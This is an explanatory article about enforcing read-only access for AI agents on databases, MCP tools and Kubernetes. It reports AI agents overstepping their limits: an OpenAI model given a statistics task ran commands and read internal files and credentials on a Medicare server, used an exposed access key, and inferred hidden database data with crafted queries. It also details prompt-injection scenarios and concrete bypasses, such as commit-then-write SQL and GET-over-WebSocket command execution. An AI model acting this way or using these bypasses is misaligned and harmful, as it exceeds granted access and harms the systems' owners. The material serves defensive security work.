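# Read-only access for AI systems to logs, registries and codebases

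## What read-only access promises and where it is enforced

Read-only access is permission to obtain the contents of a resource without permission to change it. Time-sharing computers offered it for files in the 1960s, databases offer it for tables, and organisations now extend it to AI systems that search their logs, source code and package registries (the stores from which programming tools download ready-made software components). Most of these systems are agents, which are language models that repeatedly call tools and read the results until a task is done. An agent can misread an instruction or carry out a task in an unexpected way. Read-only access limits the damage because the agent cannot change the original. The value of this protection depends on which component enforces it and on what happens to the contents after the agent reads them.

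### One request, from the model to the resource and back

Suppose an engineer asks an agent why payments failed overnight, and the agent has a tool for searching the company's logs. *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents* (Adam, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop that follows. The model produces a tool call, a piece of structured text, often in the data format JSON, that names the tool and supplies the arguments. Here, the arguments might be the payments service and the hours between midnight and six. The model never accesses the log directly. Instead, an interpreter, an ordinary deterministic program inside the application, parses the tool call and contacts the connector, the program that stands between the agent and the resource.

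The connector typically holds a credential (a password, key or token that determines what its holder may do) and presents it to the log database. The database looks up the credential's rights, runs the search and returns the matching lines. The connector passes these lines as text to the interpreter, which adds them to the messages the model has already received, and the model runs again on the longer input. It may then request another search or answer the engineer.

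The database checks the connector's credential, which can carry wider rights than the engineer has or the search needs. The rule of least privilege, that a program receives only the permissions its task needs, applies to the connector as much as to the model. The log lines enter the model's context, the text it works from, along with the engineer's question and the output of every other tool. The model can copy any of this text into the arguments of its next tool call. Adam and colleagues observed an example with Claude 4.5 Haiku. A user asked an agent to start a new project by copying a configuration file from an old one, and then to publish the project on GitHub, a site for hosting code. The file contained a private key, which the agent published, so the leak began with a read that changed nothing in the old project.

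### Integrity, confidentiality and availability

Security engineers classify harms to a resource by whether they affect its integrity, confidentiality or availability. Integrity means that nobody changes the resource without authority, confidentiality means that nobody learns its contents without authority, and availability means that the people entitled to use it can do so when they need it. Read-only access is meant to protect only integrity. It doesn't limit who else learns the contents, and a search through a year of logs can slow a database for everybody without altering a row. It also covers only the resource it applies to, so an agent with read-only access to the logs may still be allowed to rewrite the code.

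An incident in June 2026 shows how an AI system's actual access can differ from its intended access. Services Australia, which administers Medicare, Australia's public health insurance, ran a portal where anyone could look up aggregate Medicare statistics. OpenAI was training and evaluating an experimental internal model without the full safeguards of its public products, and had set it to find government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victoria. The model was supposed to answer from published statistics, according to a company statement reproduced at length in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026). SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced in September that the agent had opened both public and non-public files.

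Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) quotes the email OpenAI sent on 10 September to notify Services Australia. According to the email, the server would carry out instructions sent through its public reporting interface without an account or password. The model used this to read parts of internal program files and settings, list files, and create a small test file and read it back. In the email, OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, but its statement of 28 September lists credentials among the things the model retrieved. In both, OpenAI said it had found no sign of access to patient records.

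The test file was a minor breach of integrity. The breaches of confidentiality involved internal files, settings and credentials, and these were what the Australian government complained about. None of these accounts mentions an outage. A perfect ban on writing to that server would have prevented the test file but almost nothing else in these accounts.

For some days, people disputed whether the episode was a hack. *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal* (Martin, 2026) reported that the portal's archived code directed its statistics service to an address that required no login, so the agent might simply have used the address in the site's code. Three days later, OpenAI stated that its model had run commands and written files. The open address explains how the agent reached the server, but running commands there goes beyond an ordinary look-up. In both accounts,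 the portal's operators meant the interface to return statistics, and no component on the server restricted it to that.

### Five places to put the restriction

A label on the tool is the weakest place to enforce read-only access. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside tools and data, has since March 2025 let a connector attach short annotations to each tool it offers. One of them, `readOnlyHint`, is set to "true" if the tool does not modify its environment. If the annotation is missing, its value defaults to "false", and the client (the application that runs the model) should assume that the tool may write. In a post on the project's blog, the maintainers say that a client typically responds to "true" by skipping the dialog that asks the user to confirm (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The label's main practical effect is therefore to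 remove a check, so wrongly marking a tool "true" is worse than leaving it unlabelled, because the tool could then write without the user's confirmation.

The June 2025 revision of the specification, Model Context Protocol (2025), requires clients to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. The documentation for one of the protocol's software kits, Model Context Protocol's *Class ToolAnnotations*, states more bluntly that clients should never base decisions about tool use on annotations from untrusted servers. The maintainers held to this position in March 2026, writing that a server can claim to be read-only and still delete the user's files, and that anyone who needs a guarantee should look to deterministic controls. They also conceded that most clients treat installing a server as the sign of trust and make no further distinction, which makes the specification's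 condition rather easy to satisfy.

A tool with a read-only label can still write if its author is mistaken, careless or dishonest and the client believes the label. Carelessness is probably the most common cause. Adam and colleagues show a tool that is described as writing a file, but whose code also sends the tool's name and the size of the content to a metrics service. The same code in a search tool would make its "read-only" label false. They propose deriving the description from the code. A static analysis, which examines every path a program could take without running it, lists the tool's effects on files and networks, and a policy engine on the client blocks calls whose effects the user's policy forbids. Because the analysis cannot know in advance which file a call will touch, they add small sandboxes inside the tool that check each effect as it happens. The scheme needs the tool developer's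 cooperation and a way to prove that the server runs the code that was analyzed. The evidence for it so far is a prototype on one real tool server.

A filter on requests goes further because the connector inspects each request before forwarding it and rejects those that look like writes. A database filter, for example, might admit only queries that begin with the keyword for reading. A write gets through when the filter and the database parse the same text differently, as has happened in several database connectors. The filter's author has to foresee every form a write can take in the resource's language, and the credential behind the filter often permits all of them.

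A proxy that offers only read operations avoids that guessing. It is a separate program that exposes a few operations (list, fetch, search) and no others. An agent can then write only if one of those operations changes something when it runs, if the agent reaches the resource without going through the proxy, or if a flaw in the proxy lets a caller use the proxy's credential for other purposes. The first can happen when a tool is mislabelled. MCPProxy's *Deep Dive* (2026), a vendor's account of its own product, describes a proxy that sorts calls into read, write and destructive classes, so that an administrator can grant an agent only the first. The proxy relies on the tools' own annotations to sort them. It refuses calls in the classes the agent hasn't been granted, but a tool that writes and is wrongly marked as read-only in its `readOnlyHint` is classed as a read and allowed through.

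When an agent's credential lacks write rights, the resource itself enforces read-only access. Even if the agent sends a write request and the connector forwards it, the database finds no write permission for that credential and returns an error. A write can succeed only if the administrator granted more than intended (for instance, through a stored function that runs with its owner's rights), the database's permission check has a flaw, or the agent obtains another credential. The last of these is less unusual than it used to be. In the same review that turned up the Medicare case, OpenAI found that its agents had discovered an exposed access key and used it to query a Victorian health agency's reporting system, IT-Online reported.

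The last place to enforce read-only access is a separate copy. The operator takes a snapshot of the resource as it stood at one moment and lets the agent work on that. The agent may even be able to write to the snapshot, since this changes only the copy. Damaging the original requires a path back to it: a network connection from the copy's environment, a live credential stored in the copied data, or a routine that later merges the copy into the original. A snapshot on its own machine also protects availability, because heavy searches no longer slow the resource down for other users. It does not protect confidentiality, because the contents can now leak from two places, and the agent has to work with out-of-date data.

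Operators can combine these by labeling the tool read-only for the user's convenience and using a restricted credential to guarantee it, which is a sensible design. Even the simple options are not widely used. The MCP maintainers say about 17% of users turn on the read-only mode of GitHub's connector.

### The access matrix and the reference monitor

The theory behind all five is about fifty years old. Butler Lampson's *Protection* (1971) describes permissions as a table, called the access matrix, with a row for each user or program and a column for each resource. Each cell lists the rights that the user or program has over that resource. Access is read-only when the cell contains "read" but not "write".

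A table of permitted accesses needs a mechanism to enforce it. James Anderson's *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (1972), a report for the US Air Force, called a mechanism that checks every access against the permitted ones a reference monitor. Anderson required that nobody can tamper with the mechanism, that every access goes through it, and that it is small enough for people to analyse and test completely. An enforcement point, the component that refuses a forbidden operation, can be judged by how closely it meets these three requirements. A label doesn't meet them because it provides no mechanism for accesses to go through. A request filter tends to fail the size requirement, because it would have to understand the query language as fully as the database does to judge every query correctly. A proxy can be small, but it meets the second requirement only if the network offers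 no other route. The permission check inside a database or an operating system comes closest to meeting the second requirement, though the code around it is large.

### Why "may read" does not imply "cannot pass on"

Suppose every cell of the matrix is correct and the monitor is perfect. An agent investigates incidents for a company that keeps a private incident log and a public issue tracker, a web page where developers discuss faults:

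| | Incident log | Public tracker |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | read | read, write |
| Outsider | none | read |

An agent may be allowed to read a log and comment on a tracker, while an outsider can read the tracker but not the log. If the agent quotes the log in a helpful comment, the outsider can read the quoted text, even though the access matrix permitted every step. The matrix controls who can access the log and the tracker, but it doesn't restrict what the agent copies from one to the other.

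*Secure Computer Systems*, a series of reports that David Bell and Leonard LaPadula began for the US Air Force in 1973, gives every user, program and resource a level and sets two rules. The first, "no read up", lets a program read a resource only if the program's level is at least as high as the resource's. The second, "no write down", lets a program read one resource and write to another only if the level of the resource it writes to is at least as high as that of the resource it reads.

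Suppose there are two levels, and the log is secret while the tracker is public. The outsider, at the public level, cannot read the log. The agent, cleared for secret, can read the log and write a secret report about it, but "no write down" forbids it to comment on the tracker. The two rules alone would let the agent, and even the outsider, write to the log, since that reveals nothing. Bell and LaPadula's rules are thus close to the reverse of a read-only grant, which forbids the agent to write to the log but doesn't stop it from commenting on the tracker, so someone who wants both protections has to impose both.

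The second rule is restrictive. An agent that has read one secret line can tell the public nothing, even things that were already public, because the rule depends only on levels and not on what the agent writes. The MCP maintainers quote a similar suggestion, in which a client treats a session as tainted and from then on either blocks any action that could send data out or asks a human about it.

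Lampson's *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973) shows that a program can carry data out in many ways, even by only reading. He imagined a customer who runs somebody else's program on private data and wants to keep that data from the program's owner. The program could store the data, send it in a message, or encode it in the bill. It could also leak data with only read permission, because some systems lock a file against writing while another program has it open for reading. The program opens and closes such a file in a pattern, and an accomplice who keeps trying to write to the file learns one bit from each success or refusal. Lampson introduced the term "covert channel" for passing information through a mechanism not built for communication; his example was a program's effect on the machine's load.

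Agents seldom need such a subtle method to leak data. Fetching a web page is ordinarily labelled a read, but the agent composes the address it requests and can include words from a private log, which then reach the page's owner. This is exfiltration, the movement of protected information to someone not entitled to it, and it requires no write to the protected resource. Lampson considered a program safe if it was totally isolated, meaning that it could call no other program. For programs that must have some outside contact, he wanted the customer to be able to determine everything that enters each channel. The MCP maintainers similarly assign guarantees against exfiltration to network controls and sandboxing.

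### Five questions for any read-only arrangement

Anyone who describes a model's access as read-only should be able to name the component that would reject a write request from the model right now. Instructions telling the model not to write don't count, and neither does a "read-only" label, because neither can reject a request.

Many reads have side effects, which are changes caused by an operation meant only to return information. For example, a search adds an entry to an access log, opening a message marks it as read, and a large query takes capacity from other users. Most of these effects are harmless. The ones that matter arise when the resource has to perform an action in order to answer, as the Medicare server did when it carried out instructions from its reporting page.

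Prompt injection is text placed in material a model reads so that the model treats it as an instruction. Models cannot reliably tell such text from their user's own requests. The MCP maintainers cite a demonstration in which a calendar event's description was enough to inject instructions into an agent that could read the calendar and run code. Restricting an agent to reading is no defence, because the instruction enters through what the agent reads. Kenneth Biba's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977) sets out a strict rule, the reverse of Bell and LaPadula's, that a trusted program may not read material less trustworthy than itself. An agent breaks this rule whenever it reads customers' error messages.

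An agent that can read data may also be able to send it elsewhere. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI security, uses the term "lethal trifecta" for an agent that has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. Users routinely combine tools from several connectors, so the danger comes from the whole session and can't be found by inspecting any single tool.

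A permission check examines one request at a time, but a reader can infer hidden information by combining the answers to many permitted requests. OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that a model researching fires had queried the Fire History service of the New South Wales parks agency beyond its intended use. The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI reveals another hack into a government agency in Australia*, a reprinted ABC News report, includes a company statement that mentions summary statistics the service did not publicly offer. TechRadar's *OpenAI’s AI accessed government files, and its disclosure email was weirdly cheerful* adds that the model used crafted queries to infer hidden information about the database's structure. For statistics about people, differential privacy addresses such inference by setting a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change the probability of any published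 result, which an ordinary read permission does not do.

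## Databases: connectors that promised read-only queries

Most databases accept requests in SQL, where one line can fetch rows, change them or delete a whole table. People who connect an agent to a database usually want it to write its own queries, because nobody can predict every question a user will ask. The connector therefore has to accept arbitrary SQL without letting it change the database. The database could enforce this restriction itself by checking the connector's credential, but several connectors enforce it in their own code, where a query could get around it.

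### Anthropic's Postgres connector

Anthropic, the AI company that introduced MCP, released a reference connector for the open-source database PostgreSQL on 19 November 2024. It let agents list tables, inspect their structure and run queries. Its read-only guarantee relied on transactions. A transaction is a group of SQL statements that a database treats as a unit. It ends with either a commit, which keeps the changes, or a rollback, which discards them. PostgreSQL refuses most writes inside a read-only transaction.

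For each query, the connector took an open connection from a shared pool, opened a read-only transaction, sent the agent's SQL, rolled the transaction back and returned the connection to the pool. Datadog Security Labs' *MCP vulnerability case study* (2025) shows that the read-only transaction blocks a command to delete every table if that command is sent alone. PostgreSQL returns an error.

However, the library that sent the text to PostgreSQL accepted several statements in one string, separated by semicolons, so a string could begin with a commit and continue with a write. The commit ended the read-only transaction, and PostgreSQL then ran the write with all the rights of the connector's credential. The connector's own rollback ran too late to undo the write and produced only a warning that no transaction was open.

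An attacker doesn't need direct access to the connector. In Datadog's example, someone using a company's chatbot claims to be preparing a database migration and asks the agent to run SQL exactly as given, which the agent does.

Datadog recommends giving the connector a database user with restricted privileges, which would have prevented the deletion even outside the transaction but would not have protected other people using the same connector. A PostgreSQL user without permission to write to any table can still change many of a connection's session settings, including `statement_timeout`, the time after which the database aborts a statement. If a query changed this setting inside the transaction, the rollback would restore the old value. After a premature commit, the new value stayed with the connection when it went back to the pool. Datadog set the limit to one millisecond, and later queries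 on that connection failed if they took any longer, whoever sent them. By default the pool dropped a connection only after ten idle seconds, so steady traffic could keep the connection in the pool with the changed setting.

Datadog's fix takes a few lines of code. The connector sends the agent's text as a prepared statement, which PostgreSQL parses before running and limits to one command. A query can still commit the transaction, but it can't include another command after the commit. The connector also closes the connection after every call, which makes calls slightly slower but prevents settings from carrying over to the next user.

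A security researcher had reported the flaw through HackerOne, a service that passes such reports to companies, on 27 November 2024, eight days after the release. A Datadog engineer found it independently and submitted a report with a patch on 1 April 2025. On 9 April the engineer offered the same patch to Zed Industries, which maintained its own version of the connector and released a fix that day. Anthropic fixed its source code on 29 May, six months after the first report, and the same day archived the connector along with others it considered unready for production.

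The correction never reached most users, who install the connector from the npm package registry or as a ready-made image from Docker Hub. Both still offered the vulnerable version when Datadog published its study on 21 August 2025, and the npm package had about 21,000 downloads a week. *MCP Servers for SQL* (Vivek, 2026) dates the study to April 2026, making the flaw look more recent than it is.

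### Filters that inspect the query

Other connectors filter the text of the agent's queries. The simplest filter is a prefix check, which tests only whether the text starts with `SELECT`, the SQL keyword for fetching rows. OSV's *GHSA-65hm-pwj5-73pw* (2025), an entry in a public vulnerability database, describes a prefix check in a connector from ExecuteAutomation. The check stops a plain update or deletion, so it catches honest mistakes, but it ignores everything after the first word, including a second statement.

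A single `SELECT` can also have side effects, because it can call functions. An organisation may have written a function that updates its data, and PostgreSQL has a built-in one that ends another session. Liran Tal, who disclosed the flaw, used that built-in function through the connector's "read" tool to stop a long-running query. One form of `SELECT` in PostgreSQL creates a table, according to the manual reproduced in pgEdge's *Client Connection Defaults*.

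In research it presented in 2026, the security company Akamai reviewed about 300 official MCP servers and described flaws in three. StarTree's connector for Apache Pinot, an analytics database, checked only the beginning of each query. It also required no login when an operator ran it over HTTP, so anyone who could reach it could query any table. StarTree added an optional login in October 2025, but Akamai says the weak query check remained.

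The connector for Apache Doris, another analytics database, had a more elaborate validator and assigned each user a clearance level. Its query tool also accepted a database name as a separate argument, which the connector added to the start of the query without checking. The validator then examined only the first part of the combined text. Apache released a patch in December 2025. GitLab's *CVE-2026-11529* (2026) records a related mistake in a MySQL connector, where SQL could enter through the address of a resource the agent requested, which a filter on the query argument would not check.

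In Akamai's remaining case, part of the connector for Alibaba's RDS database service let anyone who could reach it search stored descriptions of tables without logging in or using SQL. Those descriptions can reveal what data a company keeps and where. Alibaba declined to fix the flaw.

Blocklists reject queries that contain forbidden words. ProxySQL, a program that sits between applications and their MySQL databases, combined a blocklist with a prefix check in its read-only tool for agents. Sawicki, in *CVE-2026-48774*, explains that the tool searched the whole text for forbidden strings, checked the first keyword and then sent the original text over a connection that allowed several statements. He placed a harmless `SELECT` before a command to rename a table, which was not on the blocklist. The tool reported only the result of the `SELECT`, so Sawicki had to look in the database to confirm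 that the table's name had changed. He reproduced the flaw in three official releases before version 4.0.9 fixed it.

AWS Labs, which publishes open-source tools from Amazon's cloud division, used a blocklist in its Postgres connector. AWS's *CVE-2026-85787* (2026), a bulletin of 4 September, states that the list was incomplete. An outsider could place SQL in content that a legitimate user later submitted, and the connector might then modify data even in read-only mode. HOL's *CVE-2026-85787*, a vendor's analysis of the patch, attributes part of the problem to whole-word matching. The filter blocked the command `SET`, which changes a setting, but missed a function with a longer name that does the same thing.

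HOL seems to be wrong that this function could defeat row-level security, the rules that determine which rows each user may see, by switching off the `row_security` setting. According to the manual that pgEdge reproduces, when the setting is off, a query fails if a rule would have applied, so the user sees no additional rows. HOL also says, more plausibly, that a different setting can disable triggers (code that runs automatically when data changes) and checks between tables. Only a superuser, an account exempt from normal permission checks, or a user with a specific privilege can change that setting.

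AWS's *CVE-2026-87911* (2026), published on 9 September, covers a more serious gap in the same connector. PostgreSQL's `COPY TO` command exports rows and can send them to a program on the database server. A query in the connector's default read-only mode could therefore run operating-system commands. The flaw affected only databases that customers managed themselves, and only if the connector logged in as a superuser or with the privilege to run programs. Version 1.1.7 fixed both problems. HOL dates that release to 25 June, about ten weeks before the first bulletin.

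AWS issued another bulletin on the same day, *CVE-2026-85788* (2026), about its MySQL connector. Comments inside a query could hide a statement from the connector's read-only check. The bulletin describes the read-only mode as a "best-effort safeguard" and the MySQL user's permissions as the effective boundary, although an administrator might reasonably have expected stronger protection from a mode with that name.

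Syntax-tree allowlists avoid most of these spelling problems. The connector parses the query into a tree whose nodes represent parts such as table names and function calls. It accepts the query only if every type of node and every function is on its list. Comments and capital letters don't affect the check, and a second statement is easy to detect.

Postgres MCP Pro, a connector with a "restricted mode" of this kind, failed to check some function calls. PostgreSQL allows functions in the `FROM` clause, the part of a query that names where its rows come from, and the parser gives these calls a different type of node. OSV's *CVE-2026-85620* (2026) records that the connector checked function names elsewhere but not there, so a query could call a function that reads files on the database server. The flaw exposed files but did not let the query change anything. VulnCheck's *Postgres MCP Pro 0.3.0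 Restricted-Mode Bypass via FROM-Clause Function* credits George Chen with the discovery and rates its severity at 9.2 out of 10.

*Postgres MCP Pro Restricted-Mode Bypass Exposes the Gap in AI Database Security* (Callahan, 2026), a secondary account, reports that restricted mode also used read-only transactions and that the project had released no fix by 5 September. Read-only transactions couldn't prevent this bypass. In a proposed change to DBHub, another connector, the developer calghar (2026) explains that the database role's privileges control PostgreSQL's file-reading functions, regardless of the transaction's mode.

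### What a read-only transaction allows

Even if a query cannot end the transaction early, a read-only transaction in PostgreSQL still allows some writes. The manual's *SET TRANSACTION* page lists the commands it blocks, including those that insert, update, delete or merge rows, load rows from outside, create or alter objects, and grant or revoke permissions. Programs can still write to temporary tables, which belong to one session. The manual calls this restriction a "high-level notion of read-only" because the server may still write some data to disk.

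A read-only transaction blocks `COPY FROM`, which loads data, but not `COPY TO`, so it would not have stopped the operating-system commands in the AWS case. It also permits functions that end sessions and does not limit how much work a query causes, so a careless join of several large tables can occupy the server for hours.

An administrator can make a role's transactions read-only by default. *All Your GUCs in a Row*, a guide to PostgreSQL's settings, calls this "a guardrail, not a sandbox". The default prevents a reporting job from writing by accident, but it doesn't restrain an agent that can send its own transaction commands, because, according to the manual, a session can override it for an individual transaction. Read-only mode is dependable only if the connector opens the transaction itself and then accepts a single statement, as in Datadog's repair.

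### SELECT-only roles and borrowed rights

In both of its Postgres bulletins, AWS describes a database role with minimal privileges as the strongest control. In PostgreSQL, a role is a user or group of users. For read-only work, AWS advises granting the role three privileges: `CONNECT`, to connect to the database; `USAGE`, to refer to objects in a schema (a named group of tables and functions); and `SELECT`, to read from the tables. AWS also recommends making read-only transactions the role's default and keeping the blocklist as a second layer.

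AWS warns against connecting as a superuser or as the main administrator of a database cluster. These accounts bypass row-level security, can read the tables where PostgreSQL stores credentials, and can end other users' sessions.

PostgreSQL checks a role's privileges after working out what the query means, so hiding a command in a comment or moving a function to the `FROM` clause doesn't bypass them. A role with only `SELECT` privileges would have blocked the table renaming in ProxySQL (whose MySQL databases have equivalent permissions), the operating-system commands in AWS's connector and the file reading in Postgres MCP Pro. The agent can still read everything in the tables the role covers.

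Functions can also give the role rights that nobody meant it to have. PostgreSQL normally runs a function with the rights of the user who calls it, but if the function's owner marks it `SECURITY DEFINER`, it runs with the owner's rights. This is useful when, for example, a company wants clerks to be able to record a payment without editing the accounts table directly.

The danger arises because PostgreSQL by default lets every user execute a newly created function, as Jacek Trocinski notes in a mailing list post questioning that default, *Why is EXECUTE granted to PUBLIC for all routines?* A role with only `SELECT` on one table may therefore be able to call the payment function and change the accounts. CYBERTEC's *Abusing SECURITY DEFINER functions in PostgreSQL* advises administrators to revoke PUBLIC's permission to execute every `SECURITY DEFINER` function and grant it only to the users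 who need it.

A read-only transaction covers much of this gap because it restricts everything that runs inside it, including functions that run with another user's rights. The payment function would fail when it tried to update the accounts table. The role blocks the file reading and program execution that the transaction allows, so it makes sense to use both.

Sharing one role among many agents creates a smaller problem. PostgreSQL lets an ordinary user end sessions that belong to the same role, so one person's agent can interrupt another's query even if the role has no administrative privileges.

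### Read replicas

A read replica is a second server that, unlike the snapshot described earlier, stays connected to the original, called the primary, and continually applies its changes. PostgreSQL's *Hot Standby* describes the restrictions on a replica's users, which are tighter than those of a read-only transaction. They cannot write even to temporary tables, and no command they send can switch a transaction to read-write mode.

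Queries on a read-only replica can still cause changes elsewhere. According to the PostgreSQL manual, the `dblink` extension can write to a remote database, and functions in general-purpose programming languages can act outside the database. Users can also end other sessions on the replica if their role permits it.

Heavy queries on a replica mostly don't affect the primary, which is a common reason for having a replica. They can still prevent the replica from applying new changes, so other users see old data. After a configurable delay, the replica cancels the queries to catch up. To reduce cancellations, an administrator can make the primary keep old versions of rows for as long as the replica's queries need them, but a slow query on the replica can then make the primary's tables grow.

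If the primary fails and the replica takes its place, existing sessions remain connected and can start read-write transactions. An agent that logged in with a powerful role because the replica was read-only could then write to the live database. The agent needs a restricted role on the replica, just as it does on the primary.

The table below shows the result of applying each method on its own to four requests. In every row except the one for the `SELECT`-only role, the connector's credential is assumed to have wide rights.

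| Method | Plain update | Ending another session | Owner-rights function that updates a table | Query that runs for an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix check | Refuses | Allows | Allows | Allows |
| Blocklist | Refuses if listed | Refuses if listed | Refuses if listed | Allows |
| Syntax-tree allowlist | Refuses | Refuses if it checks every function call | Refuses if it checks every function call | Allows |
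| Read-only transaction, one statement per call | Refuses | Allows | Refuses | Allows |
| `SELECT`-only role | Refuses | Allows for sessions of the same role | Allows if the role may execute it | Allows |
| Read replica | Refuses | Allows on the replica | Refuses | Allows on the replica, up to any delay limit |

### A support agent that needs two columns

Suppose a shop wants an agent to tell customers where their orders are. The `orders` table contains names, addresses and payment details, but the agent needs only the order number and the delivery status. The administrator can create a view, a stored query that users can read as if it were a table, and give a new role access to that view alone:

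```sql
CREATE SCHEMA support;
CREATE VIEW support.order_status AS
  SELECT order_id, status FROM public.orders;

CREATE ROLE support_agent LOGIN;
GRANT CONNECT ON DATABASE shop TO support_agent;
GRANT USAGE ON SCHEMA support TO support_agent;
GRANT SELECT ON support.order_status TO support_agent;

ALTER ROLE support_agent SET default_transaction_read_only = on;
ALTER ROLE support_agent SET statement_timeout = '2s';
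```

The role has no rights over `orders` itself. By default, PostgreSQL reads the underlying table with the rights of the view's owner, much as it runs the payment function with the rights of that function's owner, but the view can return only two columns. The administrator should also follow CYBERTEC's advice on owner-rights functions, because otherwise the new role can call any such function that is open to everyone in a schema the role can use.

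The connector then opens a read-only transaction, sends one prepared statement, returns at most twenty rows and closes the connection. UpGuard lists row limits and query timeouts among the protections DBHub already offers. The row limit belongs in the connector because a limit of twenty inside the view would apply before the search for an order number, so searches for most orders would find nothing.

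When a customer asks about order 1182, the agent queries the view and receives one row. If a malicious message leads the agent to request addresses, PostgreSQL returns a permission error. A request to cancel the order fails because the role cannot update anything. If the agent writes a query that compares every order with every other, PostgreSQL aborts it after two seconds. The agent could include a function that lengthens the timeout, but the new value would not apply to the query already running, and the connector discards it when the call ends.

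*Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database* (Willison, 2025) discusses a less careful version of this arrangement. In the scenario, which comes from the security firm General Analysis, a developer asks a coding assistant to list recent support tickets. The assistant connects to Supabase, a hosted PostgreSQL service, with a role that bypasses all row-level security, and reads messages that customers wrote. An instruction hidden in one of them could direct the assistant to any table in the database. In the shop's design, the same instruction could expose only order numbers and statuses.

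The design still doesn't separate one customer's data from another's. The agent can read the status of every order, twenty at a time, by sending more queries. Row-level security on `orders` may not help, because PostgreSQL applies the rules for the view's owner, who is often exempt from them. The connector needs the customer's identity, which Vivek recommends taking from the authenticated login rather than from an argument that the model fills in.

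For this task, the shop could avoid free-form SQL. The connector would contain one fixed query, take only an order number from the agent, and add the customer's identity from the login. Datadog points out that conventional applications have long restricted users to supplying values in this way, and that developers relaxed the practice because agents often need more open-ended tools. An agent that looks up deliveries doesn't need such a tool, though an analyst exploring sales data may.

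## Cluster logs and metrics: a Kubernetes read permission that allowed commands

In the database cases, the most dependable control was a role that the database itself checked. Kubernetes, an open-source system for running software across many machines, also checks requests against roles. But in January 2026, security researcher Graham Helton showed that an account with a single read permission could run commands in other programs on the same Kubernetes installation.

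### Nodes, pods and service accounts

Kubernetes runs software in containers, each of which packages a program with the files it needs. Containers that belong together form a pod. Pods run on machines called nodes, and a group of nodes managed together is called a cluster. Each node has a kubelet, a program that starts the node's containers and answers requests for information about them. Most requests to the cluster go to a central program, the API server, which checks the sender's permissions and can keep an audit log.

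A program that needs access to the cluster uses a service account, an identity with its own credential. Administrators assign roles to the account, and each role lists verbs, such as `get`, `create` and `delete`, and the resources they apply to. An account with `get` on `pods/log` can read a pod's logs. Running a command in a pod should require `create` on `pods/exec`. An administrator can therefore usually recognise a read-only role by its verbs, without knowing what each resource does.

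Monitoring tools use service accounts to collect health checks, memory use and lists of pods from every node. An AI agent that diagnoses faults needs similar data. To find out why payments failed overnight, it might check whether the payments pod ran out of memory or its node stopped responding. The operator can give the agent its own account or let it use a monitoring tool's account, in which case the agent also gets all of that account's other permissions.

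Many of those accounts have broad permissions. Monitoring tools used to collect some of their data through a kubelet port that required no login. According to Kubernetes' *KEP-2862* (2024), a design proposal, Kubernetes now disables that port by default, so the tools moved to one that checks permissions. On the new port, even listing a node's pods required access to a resource called `nodes/proxy`, which also allowed running commands in those pods.

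### How a GET request ran commands

The kubelet works out which permission a request needs from the request's address, which determines the resource, and its HTTP method, which determines the verb. It translates GET, the method for fetching something, into `get`, and POST, the method for submitting something, into `create`.

An interactive command needs a connection over which both sides can send data at any time. WebSocket, a protocol for such connections, requires the opening request to be a GET. When an account requests to run a command over WebSocket, the kubelet translates the GET into the `get` verb. No specific permission covers the command address, so the kubelet falls back on `nodes/proxy` and checks with the API server whether the account may `get` that resource. If so, the kubelet opens the connection and runs the command without checking for `create`.

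Helton also sent the kubelet a command request as a POST, from an account that had only `get`, and the kubelet rejected it. So the caller's choice of protocol determined whether `get` was enough.

He tested versions 1.34 and 1.35. An attacker needs a network connection to a kubelet and can then run commands in any pod on that kubelet's node. Some pods run the cluster's own components, so this can lead to control of the whole cluster.

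The CIS benchmark, a security checklist excerpted in Tenable's *5.1.10 Minimize access to the proxy sub-resource of nodes*, already advised administrators to grant `nodes/proxy` sparingly because it can be used to run commands. Helton showed that this required only the `get` permission, which monitoring tools routinely received.

He found 69 Helm charts that used the permission, including some from Datadog, Grafana and Elastic. A Helm chart is a package of settings for installing a program on Kubernetes. Eleven of the charts came from one company, Loft, so the total overstates their variety. Some charts requested the permission only if the user switched on an optional feature. The total also does not show how many clusters had installed the charts.

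In *nodes/proxy GET* (2026), the blogger and cluster operator zwindler singles out Rook-Ceph, which manages storage. One of its accounts had `get` on `nodes/proxy` and could also read all the cluster's secrets, Kubernetes' term for stored passwords and keys. Anyone who took over Rook could have collected the secrets and then run commands in other pods.

The audit log would have contained little evidence of this, because the API server writes that log and a direct connection to the kubelet bypasses the API server. According to the Kubernetes security documentation, direct access also bypasses admission control, the checks that can reject changes that break a cluster's rules. The log can still record the kubelet's check of whether the account may `get` `nodes/proxy`, but it does not record the command. The kubelet can make the same check when a monitoring tool lists pods, so an investigator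 cannot tell from that entry which of the two happened. The kubelet also caches recent results, so a second command may not produce an entry.

### Intended behaviour or a flaw

Helton reported the problem to the Kubernetes security team on 1 November 2025. The team closed the report as intended behaviour on 23 January 2026 and did not assign the problem a number in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. He published his findings three days later.

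The team agreed that `nodes/proxy` was risky but objected to the obvious fix, which was to have both the kubelet and the API server recognise requests to run commands and require `create` as well as `get`. It considered this brittle, wrong in design and possibly incomplete. It preferred to give monitoring tools narrower permissions so they would no longer need `nodes/proxy`. It also hoped that the documentation made the situation clear. The maintainers strengthened its warnings two days after Helton published, and Kubernetes' *Kubelet authentication/authorization* now states that `get` on `nodes/proxy` "is not a read-only permission".

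Helton replied that the project had already fixed the same mistake in the API server. According to Kubernetes' *KEP-4006*, roles with only `get`, such as a typical "viewer" role, became able to run commands through the API server when `kubectl`, the standard command-line client, switched to WebSocket. The maintainers treated this as a way to gain unauthorised privileges and made the API server check for `create` too, a change Helton dates to version 1.35. The check does not apply to direct connections to the kubelet.

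He also argued that the fix would follow existing patterns in the code, because the kubelet already matches certain addresses to their own permissions. He objected that narrower permissions would not correct the underlying mistake. Any account that kept `get` on `nodes/proxy` could still run commands.

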